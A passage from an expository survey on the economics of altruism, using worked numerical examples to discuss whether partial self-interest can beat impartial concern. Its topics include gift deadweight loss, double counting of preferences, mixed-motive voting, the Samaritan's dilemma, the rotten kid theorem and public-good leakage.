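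This argument doesn't require the manufacturers to be selfish. Povey opens his survey with Hayek's 1960 complaint that people confuse the freedom to pursue one's own aims with the pursuit of selfish aims. A charity that buys tinned food for a famine also raises the price of tin, and manufacturers respond as they would to any other buyer.

Prices are also a poor guide to welfare when incomes are unequal. If welfare is again the logarithm of income, someone with an income of 100 will pay about a hundred times as much for the same small benefit as someone with an income of 1. An altruist who treated prices as a direct measure of need would conclude that the richer person needs the benefit about a hundred times as much.

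### How much pollution is too much?

Where there is no price, well-meaning people may not know what to do. The economists William Baumol and Roland McKean contributed to *Altruism, Morality & Economic Theory*, a 1975 volume edited by Phelps, when many people were calling on companies to take more responsibility for society. According to Phelps, Baumol thought that if all businesses suddenly wanted to do good in all their dealings, they might do more harm than good unless something guided their efforts.

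Suppose the impartial owners of two factories follow a rule such as "do not pollute too much". Each factory releases 10 units of waste into a river, and each unit does 5 units of harm to people downstream. The first factory can cut its waste at a cost of 1 per unit, and the second at a cost of 9. Neither owner knows how much harm the waste does, so each decides that cutting half is reasonable. Together they spend 5 + 45 = 50 to prevent 50 units of harm, so society gains nothing. If the first factory had cut all its waste and the second none, they would have spent 10 to prevent the same harm, for a gain of 40.

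A charge of 5 per unit of waste would produce this result even if both owners were selfish. The first would stop polluting because that is cheaper than paying, and the second would pay. Impartial owners would make the same choices without a charge if they were told the figure of 5. The well-meaning owners did not know this figure, and they would not have learned it by caring less about the people downstream.

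McKean considered what society saves when people can trust each other to follow ethical rules. Patients, for example, rely on doctors' professional codes instead of checking every treatment. He asked whether companies could be trusted in the same way with product safety and the environment. He concluded that such codes have worked because enlightened self-interest supports them, which it does only in some fields. Baumol thought companies could contribute most by being open about their interests and sharing what they know with legislators. The second factory's owner could do that by telling the town how much it would cost to cut the waste.

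### Presents that people would not have bought

Gifts directly test how well people can choose for someone they care about. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, surveyed Yale economics students about the presents they received the previous Christmas. He reasoned that a giver with $10 to spend can usually do no better than buy what the recipient would have bought with the money. If the recipient values the present at less than its price, the difference is a loss to society, because nobody else receives it.

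In the first survey, 86 students estimated the total that others had paid for their gifts and the most they would have paid for those gifts, ignoring sentimental value. On average, they estimated that the gifts had cost $438 and said they would have paid $313. In the second survey, 58 students valued 278 gifts individually, stating how much cash they would have been equally content to receive. Waldfogel expected higher valuations this time because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The average value was $462, and the average cost was $509. He concluded that between a tenth and a third of the value of holiday gifts is lost.

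The second survey also showed who chose well. For gifts other than cash, students valued the presents at these shares of their estimated price:

| Giver | Number of gifts | Average value as a share of price | How often this kind of giver gave cash or gift certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 31 | 99% | 6% |
| Partners | 8 | 92% | 0% |
| Parents | 113 | 87% | 10% |
| Siblings | 49 | 86% | 6% |
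| Aunts and uncles | 24 | 64% | 14% |
| Grandparents | 15 | 63% | 42% |

Some of these groups are tiny, and the figure for friends depends heavily on two presents that the recipients valued at more than three times their price. But people who saw less of the students, or were much older, generally chose worse presents. If affectionate grandparents waste over a third of what they spend, people who choose things for strangers may waste more.

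Other economists disputed whether gifts lose value at all, a debate reviewed in Principe and Eisenhauer's *Gift-giving and deadweight loss* (2009). In 1996, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed Harvard students, staff and members of the public, and found that people valued their gifts at 2.14 times the price on average. The median was only 1.11, according to the American Economic Association's *Did holiday gift giving just create a multi-billion-dollar loss for the economy?* (2015), so a few prized presents must have raised the average. Waldfogel replied that Solnick and Hemenway had asked about only three gifts each, so people may have picked their favourites. Bradley Ruffle and Orit Tykocinski found in 2000 that the wording also mattered, because people gave higher values when asked what sum would make them "equally happy", as Solnick and Hemenway had done, than when asked what sum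 would leave them indifferent.

John List and Jason Shogren held an auction in which 36 students could sell their presents for real money, and the students valued the presents at 1.21 to 1.35 times the price. Real money makes people think harder about their answers, but people also tend to grow attached to things they own, which raises the price they ask.

Principe and Eisenhauer then checked another weak point, that recipients might not know what their gifts had cost. They had 105 students look up the market prices or ask the givers. The students' guesses about the prices were almost exactly right on average. Gifts other than cash and gift cards lost about 7 percent of their value.

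Gifts are most usefully compared with what people buy for themselves, since shoppers often value a purchase at more than its price. Waldfogel (2004), in *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?*, found that people's own purchases gave them 10 to 18 percent more value per dollar than gifts did. Even a gift that the recipient values at its full price could therefore be worth less to them than the money.

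Most of these surveys asked people to ignore sentimental value, which may make a scarf from one's grandmother worth more than the same scarf from a shop. But a better-chosen scarf from her would have been worth still more, so a poor choice is still wasteful.

Impartial people can allow for their ignorance. In Waldfogel's second survey, recipients got an average of 84 cents of value from each dollar spent on gifts other than cash. At that rate, a gift raises total welfare only if a dollar's worth of goods does the recipient at least 1.19 times as much good as it would do the giver. Otherwise, an impartial person would keep the money or give cash. The grandparents in the survey seem to have understood this, since they were the worst at choosing presents and by far the most likely to give money.

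Overconfidence would be more damaging than ignorance. Suppose everyone believes their help does 50% more good than it does. Someone with an altruism weight of θ then gives up c to bring someone else b whenever 1.5θb is at least c. Total welfare peaks at θ = 2/3, because 1.5θ then equals 1 and people help exactly when b is at least c. With equal concern (θ = 1), they would give up as much as 15 to bring someone 10.

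This is a valid argument for partial self-interest, but it depends on people overestimating how much good their help does. If they believed their help did only two thirds as much good as it does, society would do best if they gave other people's welfare 1.5 times the weight of their own. Equal concern is still best when people are merely uncertain, because an impartial person who allows for uncertainty correctly makes the best choices possible given what they know.

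### Counting some people twice

A government could ask people what they want and add up the answers. For example, it might ask the people downstream of the two factories what clean water is worth to them. But if the answers include people's concern for each other, the sum can be misleading.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. To put numbers on it, suppose that 40 people would swim, 50 would go to the theatre, and each would gain 1 unit of welfare. Another 30 people would use neither, but they admire athletes and want the pool as strongly as the swimmers do. If the town adds up everyone's preferences, the pool wins by 70 to 50, although the theatre would produce more welfare. This happens because the swimmers' enjoyment is counted twice, once through their own preferences and again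 through their admirers' preferences.

If everyone cared equally about everyone else, adding up preferences would leave the ranking unchanged, and the theatre would still win. Uneven concern distorts the ranking because it gives popular people's preferences extra weight, while lonely people's preferences get only the weight they give them themselves.

Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should have. He argued that a government that claims to count everyone equally should leave external preferences out. He was worried about both kind external preferences and prejudiced ones, such as a racist's wish that black people should have less. John Harsanyi at first proposed excluding only antisocial preferences, such as malice, envy and sadism. He later accepted Dworkin's broader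 rule, which also excludes kind preferences.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1979 that "double counting" is the wrong name for this. Each admirer has one preference, he argued, and counting it once gives the admirer the same weight as anyone else, while ignoring it would mean not counting the admirer at all. Hart has a point if the town is holding a vote in which everyone deserves an equal say. But if the town is measuring total welfare, the admirers' answers should be left out of the total, because they don't describe how well the admirers' own lives would go.

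Babies and people not yet born can't state preferences, so their interests may be included in the sum only because someone else cares about them. A town that excluded external preferences, such as concern for others, would have to estimate these interests separately.

The same difficulty arises in cost–benefit analysis, where economists compare what a project costs with what people would pay for it. Suppose a flood wall costs £1,200 and is worth £1,000 to Ruth. Her brother Tom lives on a hill, but he gives her welfare half the weight of his own, so he would pay up to £500 for her to have the wall. Together they seem willing to pay £1,500, so the wall looks worth building.

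However, £500 is what Tom would pay for Ruth to gain £1,000, and she gains that much only if she pays nothing for the wall. If he pays £500 and she pays the other £700, she gains £300, which he values at only £150, so he would rather not have the wall. If she pays the whole £1,200, she loses £200, which Tom doesn't want either. No way of dividing the bill makes them both prefer the wall. Someone who cares about another person's welfare also cares about what that person has to pay. An analyst who includes Tom's concern for Ruth's benefits but not his concern for her costs therefore counts her benefits twice and her costs once.

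The economist Theodore Bergstrom showed in 1982 that concern like Tom's gives a government no reason to spend more on people's safety than it would if everyone were selfish. Michael Jones-Lee later pointed out an exception. If Tom cares about Ruth's safety but not about what else she could do with her money, he isn't troubled by her share of the bill, and economists who judge projects by people's preferences have reason to include his £500. The £500 still doesn't count toward total welfare, because the wall doesn't improve Tom's own life.

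### When some vote for themselves and others for everyone

Voting also becomes harder to interpret when motives differ. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) recounts an example that the philosopher Jonathan Wolff published in 1994. Of 100 voters, 40 would gain from a measure and 60 would lose. Only a fifth of each group thinks the measure serves the common good. The 40 gainers all vote for it out of self-interest. The 60 losers vote for what they believe to be the common good, so 12 of them support it. The measure passes by 52 votes to 48, although most voters lose from it and most think it does not serve the common good.

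The outcome depends on who votes from which motive:

| How people vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for their own interests | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone votes for the common good as they see it | 20 | 80 |
| Gainers vote for their interests, losers for the common good | 52 | 48 |
| Gainers vote for the common good, losers for their interests | 8 | 92 |
| Half of each group votes from each motive | 30 | 70 |

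The measure passes in only one of the five cases, when the people who set their interests aside are the ones who would lose, and only because some of them are mistaken about its effects. If all 60 losers had judged correctly that the measure would do more harm than good, it would have failed by 40 to 60. Wolff says his key assumption is that people with moral motives can be wrong about what morality requires. He concludes that a democratic vote doesn't reliably reveal either the majority's interest or the common good.

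This result doesn't arise when everyone has the same altruism weight. Suppose each gainer gains 1 and each loser loses 1. A gainer who understands the effects counts their own gain of 1 plus θ times the net effect on everyone else, which is 39 − 60 = −21, so they vote for the measure only if θ is below 1/21, or about 0.05. Similarly, a loser who wrongly believes that 60 other people would gain and 39 would lose votes for the measure only if θ is above 1/21. Below that weight, people vote for their own interests and the measure fails by 40 to 60, while above it they vote for what they believe is the common good and the measure fails by 20 to 80. Wolff's problem arises only if some people are selfish and others are not, as when only some citizens follow Meade's advice to vote altruistically.

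Even when everybody votes in their own interest, a vote shows only how many people want something, not how much they want it. If 40 voters each gained 2 from a measure and 60 each lost 1, it would raise total welfare by 20 and still fail. *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent*, points out that altruistic voters can make this worse. Many people vote out of duty although they have little stake in the issue, and unless voters can trade votes, theirs count as much as those of the people most affected.

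Suppose that 25 people would gain 3 each from a measure, 15 would lose 1 each, and 60 would be unaffected. If only those affected vote, the measure passes by 25 to 15 and total welfare rises by 60. If the other 60 also vote, out of duty, and 36 of them wrongly think the measure is harmful, it fails by 49 to 51. In that case, the unaffected people would have done more good by not voting. But if just over half of them had judged correctly, the measure would have passed by a wider margin than it would have without their votes.

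### Could altruists just say what they want?

The simplest reply to the information argument is that altruists can tell each other what they want. Impartial people have no reason to lie, because they all share the goal of maximizing total welfare. If everyone else is honest, a false report can only lead to a worse choice.

Partly selfish people do have a reason to lie. Suppose Priya and Sam both want the last ticket to a concert, which is worth 30 to her and 20 to him. Each says how much the ticket is worth to them, and whoever names the higher figure gets it free. If Sam gives Priya's enjoyment half the weight of his own, her going is worth 15 to him, less than the 20 he would get from going himself. So he exaggerates, and she does too if she expects him to. The figures are then a poor guide to who wants the ticket more.

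A price solves this problem. Suppose the winner pays the seller the amount the loser named, and each bidder cares about the seller as much as about the other bidder. If Priya honestly says 30, Sam can win only by naming a higher figure and paying 30 for something worth 20 to him. He loses 10 and the seller gains 30, which comes to −10 + 30θ for Sam, where θ is his altruism weight. If he honestly says 20, Priya gains 10 and the seller gains 20, which is worth 30θ to him. Honesty is therefore better for him by 10, whatever θ is.

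Selfish, partly selfish and impartial people all reveal what they want when there is a price, but only impartial people do so without one. The price makes up for a lack of altruism, as private reward does in motivating effort. An impartial society can also use prices if it finds them convenient.

Altruists who rely on talking would still face two difficulties. Some would hide their wants out of politeness, and two people who do this can make sacrifices that work against each other. Honest people may also not know how strongly they want something compared with other people, since "I'd love to go" can express a mild wish or a strong one. Having to give something up for a ticket forces people to consider what it is worth to them. This is a good reason to ask people to choose under a budget, which impartial people could agree to do.

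### Buying from someone who knows more

Self-interested people also conceal information. Phelps lists kinds of restraint that markets depend on when buyers can't check everything, such as advertising truthfully when a lie would go unnoticed and disclosing a fault the buyer would have missed. In the same volume, the economist Kenneth Arrow argues that truthfulness makes markets more efficient wherever sellers know more about quality than buyers, and that some markets wouldn't work without it.

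*Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) works out how much altruism such a market would need. A seller names a price and a buyer simultaneously decides the most they will pay. They trade if the price is no higher than that maximum. In the hardest version, the seller knows whether the item is good or bad, but the buyer knows only the odds. Trading a good item leaves the pair better off overall, while trading a bad one leaves them worse off.

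For example, suppose that 80 percent of used machines are good. A good machine is worth 6 to its seller and 10 to the buyer. A bad one is worth 4 to its seller, who can use it for parts, and 2 to the buyer. The best result is for people to trade only good machines, which gives an average gain of 3.2. If they trade both kinds, the average gain is 2.8. Rivero-Wildemauwe's formulas, which cover weights from 0 up to but not including 1, give these equilibria:

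| Altruism weight θ | Only good machines change hands (gain 3.2) | Both kinds change hands (gain 2.8) | No trade (gain 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | possible | possible |
| 0.5 | possible | possible | possible |
| 0.9 | possible | possible | no |

The best result is for only the good machines to be sold. Selfish people can't reach it, because at any price high enough for the owner of a good machine to sell, the owner of a bad one will sell too. People who give others' gains and losses half the weight of their own can reach it at a price of 5. The owner of a good machine loses 1 by selling but values the buyer's gain of 5 at 2.5, and so sells. The owner of a bad machine keeps it, because the buyer's loss of 3 counts as 1.5, which is more than the 1 the owner would gain.

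At a price of 8, however, the owner of the bad machine gains 4 while the buyer loses 6, so an owner with a weight of one half sells. Buyers still accept the price because most machines are good. A pair can therefore get stuck in the worse kind of trade, and in this example this can happen at any weight below 1.

In one possible equilibrium, no trade happens because each side expects the other to be unreasonable. The seller asks far too much, the buyer offers nothing, and neither can do better by changing its price alone. This stops being an equilibrium once θ exceeds 0.6, because the owner of a good machine would then rather give it away than keep it.

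In another version, all trades are worthwhile but the seller doesn't know how much the buyer wants the item. Rivero-Wildemauwe finds that sellers may still set prices that shut out less eager buyers, however close the altruism weight is to 1. But if all trades are worthwhile and only the quality is uncertain, enough altruism guarantees that every trade goes ahead.

Some of these failures at high weights involve very odd prices. At a weight of 0.9, the owner of a bad machine will sell it only for 22 or more, although even a good one is worth only 10 to the buyer. The buyer agrees because they value the seller having the money nearly as much as having it themselves. If buyers refused to pay more than 10, owners would stop selling bad machines at any weight above 0.75.

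When θ is exactly 1, the failures disappear even without such a limit. Impartial people don't mind who ends up with the money, so the owner of a bad machine never wants to sell it, and the buyer never refuses a good one because of its price. Raising θ first makes the best result possible and then rules out the worst, so the machine example doesn't support an interior peak.

Rivero-Wildemauwe also considers non-altruistic people who ask themselves how they would fare if the other person traded by the same rules as they do. When every trade is worthwhile and buyers expect good enough quality, giving this question even a little weight against one's own gain rules out all the inefficient equilibria. With the used machines, the question needs at least half the weight in a person's decisions for the best result to be possible, and more than about 65 percent for it to be certain.

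## Does the promise of help make people less careful?

An altruist who knows exactly what someone needs can still do harm if that person counts on being rescued. A son who expects his parents to pay his debts has less reason to avoid running them up. In a 1975 essay, James Buchanan named this problem the Samaritan's dilemma, after the biblical traveller who stops to help an injured stranger.

In Buchanan's game, a helper decides whether to give and a recipient decides whether to work. Whatever the recipient does, the helper would rather give than not, but he would most like to give to someone who works. The recipient works only if no help is coming. The helper therefore gives, and the recipient stays idle. To change this outcome, the helper would need what Buchanan called strategic courage, a willingness to withhold help now, even though this leaves both of them worse off, so that the recipient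 starts to provide for himself. An article in ProMarket stresses that Buchanan was also writing about inequality and personal responsibility, not only about how help can harm those who receive it.

### Help that comes too late

Suppose Leo has 10 to live on for two years, and his welfare in each year is the natural logarithm of what he spends. He is selfish. His sister Maria has 15 for the second year and gives his welfare half the weight of her own. If he reaches the second year with nothing, she gives him 5 and keeps 10, because at that point another unit does him exactly twice as much good as it does her. Leo knows this, so he spends all 10 in the first year. His own welfare is

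ln 10 + ln 5 = 3.91.

If he had received the same 5 at the start and spread his 15 evenly over the two years, he would have had

ln 7.5 + ln 7.5 = 4.03.

Maria has 10 left in both cases, so the difference is pure waste.

Leo's choice is reasonable. If he saved one unit, Maria would give him two thirds of a unit less, so he would have only a third of a unit more to spend. If he expected nothing from her, he would spend 5 a year and end up with 3.22. Maria can announce that she won't help, but he has no reason to believe her, because she will prefer to give once he is penniless.

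*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* shows that when the helper is altruistic enough, Buchanan's game ends with help for an idle recipient, but that this outcome is Pareto efficient and so "not a dilemma at all". This is right when the recipient's only choice is whether to work, because working would make him worse off. But it doesn't apply to Leo, who could gain without making Maria worse off.

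Buchanan assumed nothing about why the helper helps. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to his model and finds that altruism alone can't explain every version of the dilemma. To explain them all, the helper must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing back. Maria doesn't have this dislike, and minds Leo's overspending only because of how it affects them both.

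### A helper who overspends to protect herself

Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists are open to exploitation, which can lead a family to behave in ways that leave all its members worse off. They add that altruists may be unwilling to punish people who break agreements.

In their example, as Povey summarises it, the helper decides how much to spend in the first period, then the recipient does the same, and finally the helper divides what she has left between the two of them. The recipient overspends because he expects a gift. The helper expects this and overspends first, so that she will have less to give.

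Suppose Maria has 30 for the two years, Leo has 10, and she now gives his welfare a quarter of the weight of her own. If Leo saved 5 for the second year, he would not be poor enough for her to give him anything, and she would choose to spend 15 a year on herself. But if she keeps 15 for the second year, Leo can spend his 10 at once and then receive 3 from her, which is better for him than spending 5 each year. To prevent this, she spends 17.5 in the first year and keeps 12.5. Her gift would then be only 2.5, which makes spending everything no better for Leo than saving, and we can assume that he saves.

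| Maria's altruism weight | Maria spends, year 1 | Maria spends, year 2 | Leo spends, year 1 | Leo spends, year 2 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 8.63 |
| 0.25 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 | 8.61 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 9.06 |

At a weight of one quarter, Maria's willingness to help Leo leaves her worse off than if she were selfish, and he is no better off because she never helps him. Her loss is small, and it disappears when she cares more. At one half, she stops trying to deter Leo and supports him instead, which raises the total because he is much poorer than she is.

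If Leo also had a weight of one quarter, little would change. Maria could then keep about 13.2 for the second year without tempting him, but total welfare would still be slightly lower than if both were selfish.

Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, extend the problem to any two parties whose concerns overlap, such as relatives, a welfare office and its client, or two units of one organisation. One party may free-ride on the other's concern, and the outcome may be wasteful. Lindbeck and Weibull compare this with what the economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint, where a state-owned firm spends carelessly because it expects the state to cover its losses. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, give saving for old age as the main example. People save too little because they expect others to support them, and everyone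 would gain if they could all commit not to help.

Expectations can decide whether this happens. *Blast from the past* (Barczyk and Kredler, 2021) explains that when helper and recipient choose their savings at the same time, there can be both a "virtuous" equilibrium, in which the recipient saves and needs no help, and a "rotten" one, in which he relies on a gift. When Maria has 30 and Leo is selfish, both equilibria exist at a weight of 0.19. If she expects him to save, she keeps 15 for the second year, which isn't enough to tempt him to rely on her. If she expects to have to rescue him, she keeps about 16.3, which is enough to make him do so.

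### Why a rotten kid might behave well

Gary Becker, another economist, argued in 1974 that generosity can have the opposite effect. According to his rotten kid theorem, if the head of a family cares about all its members and gives money to each of them, even a selfish child will act to maximize the family's total income.

Suppose a parent earns 90 and a selfish child earns 10. Welfare is again the logarithm of income, and the parent gives the child's welfare half the weight of her own. She divides their joint income of 100 so that the child has a third, 33.3. If he can do something that costs him 3 and brings her 5, he does it, because their joint income rises to 102 and his third rises to 34. For the same reason, he would turn down a chance to gain 3 if it cost her 5.

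David Friedman points out in *The Economics of Altruism* that this works without punishment. The parent need not know who caused the change in her income. The same holds for a boy who would enjoy kicking his little sister. If the kick pleases him less than it hurts her, the parent will respond to her unhappiness and his good mood by spending more on her and less on him. He will end up worse off than if he had left her alone, even if the parent notices only how happy each of them is.

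Leo and the child both depend on someone generous, but only the child behaves well. The child's income goes into a sum that the parent divides after the child has acted, so the child can get more only by increasing that sum. By the time Maria gives, she can no longer redistribute what Leo spent in the first year.

Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, states the condition exactly. Each child's utility must have the form

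A(a)·x + Bᵢ(a),

where x is the money the child has to spend, a stands for everything that the members of the family do, and A is the same for every child. What people do may then change how much welfare there is to share, but not the rate at which the parent can turn one child's welfare into another's. If a child can change that rate, he may gain by making the family poorer, as long as this makes his own happiness a cheaper thing for the parent to buy. The theorem also requires that the parent really does give to everyone, and that she gives each of them more when the family has more.

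The condition often fails. Bergstrom mentions that children who care about leisure as well as money can get larger gifts by being idle, if free time makes money more enjoyable. The condition also fails when people choose between spending now and spending later, as Leo does, and it can fail for all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to move house or have a child. Later work, including *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility (2015)*, has found somewhat wider conditions under which selfish children still serve the family.

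The evidence from families is also discouraging. If a generous head of a family pooled and divided everyone's income, each relative's share wouldn't depend on who earned the money, because gifts would make up the difference. Povey reports that this prediction failed in studies of extended families in both the United States and Japan.

Dijkstra (2006), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, combines the two results by asking when the altruist should act. She can get the outcome she most wants by giving first if the selfish person's later actions affect, at the margin, only himself. She can get it by giving last if he can't change the price of his own welfare in the way Bergstrom describes. So a parent should pay for a child's studies at the start if only the child gains or loses by how he uses the money, but should wait until everyone has done their work before sharing out the profits of a family shop.

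### Giving less so that others give more

Generosity can also weaken other people's efforts when nobody receives a gift. *Optimal Altruism in Public Good Provision* (Hahn and Ritz, 2014) studies two parties, such as countries cutting their carbon emissions, who each contribute to something that benefits both. The more one contributes, the less a further contribution is worth, so the other cuts back. Hahn and Ritz call the fraction of the first party's contribution lost this way leakage.

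For example, suppose a total contribution of X gives each party a benefit of 10X − X²/2, and contributing x costs x²/2. Leakage is one half when the other party is selfish. The first party is impartial, but it can decide in advance how much weight to put on the other's welfare when it contributes.

| Weight the first party acts on | Weight the second party acts on | First party contributes | Second party contributes | Total welfare |
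|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 77.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.29 | 2.86 | 78.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 78.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 80.0 |

An impartial party facing a selfish one does best by acting as if it cared half as much as it does. If it contributes 5, a small cut does almost no direct harm, because 5 is the best response to what the other party gives. But the cut leads the other party, which gives far too little, to give more.

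In this example, the second party would choose to act entirely selfishly even if its true weight were as high as 6/13, or about 0.46. Hahn and Ritz conclude that one can't tell how much a country cares about others from how little it does.

Sometimes any generosity lowers the total. Suppose both parties start out acting selfishly, each further unit brings the first party 3 and the second party 1, and leakage is one half. If the first party gives one more unit, the second gains 1, but the first loses 1.5 because the second cuts back by half a unit.

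Hahn and Ritz also apply the model to families. A parent might want to help with homework on four days out of five, realise that the child does less whenever help is available, and decide to help on only two.

All this requires that the generous party can commit itself in advance and that the others can see it has done so. A country might leave the decision to a politician who cares less about foreigners than its voters do, and a parent might hire a tutor for only two days a week. If both sides do this, both can lose. In the example, two parties with a true weight of one half would reach a total of 79.7 if they acted on that weight. If each can choose in advance how selfishly to act, both choose to act entirely selfishly, and the total is 77.8.

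How much this matters depends on the size of the leakage. Hahn and Ritz cite estimates for climate policy that mostly lie between 5 and 40 percent, with many below 20, so a country that cuts its emissions usually achieves most of the reduction it intended. Likewise, Povey notes that when taxes pay for a public good, private donations fall by much less than they would if people cared only about how much of the good there was. In Banerjee (2021), *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences*, a group provides more of a public good when all its members become more altruistic. Similarly, the total welfare of the two parties in the table rises steadily if the weights they act on rise together, and is highest when both act impartially.

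### Ways to help without inviting carelessness

The most obvious remedy is for helpers to make a binding promise never to help. When Maria had 30 and gave Leo's welfare a weight of one quarter, such a promise would have let her spend 15 a year without harming him. But when she had 15 for the second year and gave his welfare a weight of one half, it would have lowered total welfare from 6.21 to 5.93, counting her second year and both of his. Leo would have saved, but he would also have been much poorer. Maria would still have wanted to make the promise, because she counts his loss at only half. Refusing help is also cruel to people who were careful but unlucky, and helpers often can't tell them apart from the careless.

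Helping early can work better. If Maria gives Leo 5 out of her 15 at the start, he could still spend everything and ask again, but she would have only 10 left and would give him 3.3. He does better by spending 7.5 a year and never asking. Barczyk and Kredler call such a gift a "shot to autarky", because the recipient can live on his own means afterwards, and they show that it can lead him to save more than he would have without it. The gift has to be big enough, at least about 4.5 in this case, and it has to leave the helper with less. If Maria found the 5 elsewhere and still had 15 for the second year, Leo would spend all 15 at once and she would give him another 5. Barczyk and Kredler add that when the relationship has no fixed end, the recipient may use up the gift and ask again, so the helper may not make it in the first place.

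Help in kind makes it harder to spend a gift and come back for more. Maria could buy Leo a training course or flood insurance. This works only if he can't sell what she gives him and it reduces his need for a later rescue. If she paid his second-year rent in advance, he would still spend his own 10 at once. With help in kind, Maria also again faces the difficulty of choosing well for someone else.

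Lindbeck and Weibull suggest compulsory social security. If the law had made Leo put 5 aside when Maria had 30, she could have spent 15 a year and he would have been as well off as before. Unlike a promise to refuse help, the rule doesn't depend on her resolve. But it also binds people who nobody would have rescued and who have good reasons to spend early, such as illness or young children. Insurance has a similar problem. People whose losses are covered may take less care, so insurers often leave part of the loss with the customer.

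### When the recipient cares about the helper

In nearly all these examples, the person who relies on help ignores what it costs the helper. Suppose Leo can pay 2 for a precaution that removes a 30 percent chance of losing 10, and that Maria would cover 6 of the loss. On average, the precaution saves him 1.2 and her 1.8. If he is selfish, he doesn't take it, although it saves the two of them 3 in total. If he is altruistic and gives Maria's savings a weight of θ relative to his own, he takes it when 1.2 + 1.8θ is at least 2, which requires θ to be at least about 0.44.

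Saving works in much the same way. The next table uses the first example again, where Leo has 10 for two years and Maria has 15 for the second year, but now both have the same altruism weight.

| Altruism weight θ of both | Leo spends, year 1 | Leo spends, year 2 | Maria spends, year 2 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5.93 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5.93 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 5.89 |
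| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6.21 |
| 0.75 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 6.33 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 6.36 |

Up to a weight of about 0.21, Leo can't expect enough help from Maria to make running out of money worthwhile. Just above that, he starts to rely on her, and total welfare drops from 5.93 to 5.78. Stark warned about this kind of dip. Total welfare doesn't recover until the weight reaches about 0.27. It then keeps rising until equal concern, where Leo saves the amount that is best for both of them.

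The table shows that Leo and Maria run into the problem even when their weights are equal, as long as those weights are below 1. Povey says that the problem relies on people being altruistic to different degrees, because nobody who was fully altruistic would be tempted to exploit anyone. His reason is sound, but it doesn't show that people must differ. Making only the helper impartial wouldn't solve the problem. If Leo were selfish and his sister impartial, he would still spend his 10 at once, and she would then give him 7.5.

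Hertzberg (2016), in *Time-Consistent Individuals, Time-Inconsistent Households*, finds a similar pattern where people share their money outright. Members of a household who care about each other, but less than about themselves, save too little and spend too much on themselves, because each draws on money that partly belongs to the others. Suppose two people share 20, each takes what they like in the first year, and they split the rest in the second. With logarithmic welfare, each takes 20/(3 + θ) in the first year, where θ is the weight they give the other's welfare. That is 6.7 if they are selfish (θ = 0), 5.7 if θ is one half, and 5, the best amount, if they are impartial (θ = 1). Here even a little concern for the other person helps, because the money is already shared and each can take advantage of the other even if neither is generous.

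People also don't have to be perfectly impartial to avoid most of the waste. If Leo and Maria both had a weight of 0.9, total welfare would be within 0.01 of the best possible.

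## Can concern for others make everyone worse off when choices interact?

Leo relied on Maria because he gave her losses less weight than his own gains. Two impartial people would never exploit each other this way, but they can still end up with a bad outcome when the best choice for each depends on what the other does. Corts describes a coordination problem that altruists face and selfish people don't.

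### Two students and an exam

Two students each decide whether to study for an exam. If both study, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one studies, that student gets 2 and the other gets −4.

A selfish student studies whatever the other does, because studying always gives 2, while not studying gives −4 if the other studies and 0 if the other doesn't. Both study, and their total welfare is 4. An impartial student also studies if the other does, since this makes the total 4 instead of −2. But if the other doesn't study, studying alone lowers the total from 0 to −2. Impartial students therefore have two equilibria, one in which both study and one in which neither does. The worse equilibrium, in which neither studies, appears once the altruism weight θ reaches 1/2, because when one student studies alone, that student gains 2 and the other loses 4.

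As proved earlier, the best outcome is still an equilibrium for impartial people, but they are no longer certain to reach it. A society can therefore do best when people are partly self-interested. Suppose the same two people can also give each other the gift from the first example, which lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3.

| Altruism weight θ | Total from gifts | Total from the exam | Total welfare |
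|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| from 1/3 to just under 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| from 1/2 to 1 | 4 | 4 or 0 | 8 or 4 |

Only people with a weight between 1/3 and 1/2 are sure of getting 8. They care enough to give but not enough to hesitate over the exam. This supports partial self-interest without assuming that anyone is ignorant or lazy. The strength of the argument depends on how often impartial people would end up in the bad equilibrium.

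In this example, impartial students probably wouldn't end up in the bad equilibrium often. Each does best to study unless more than 75 percent sure that the other won't, so the bad equilibrium lasts only if both are that sure.

### Sacrifices that cancel out

Corts also discusses O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi". Della sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, while Jim sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Each sacrifice would have made sense if the other person hadn't made one too. If both had been selfish, Della would have kept her hair and Jim would have kept his watch.

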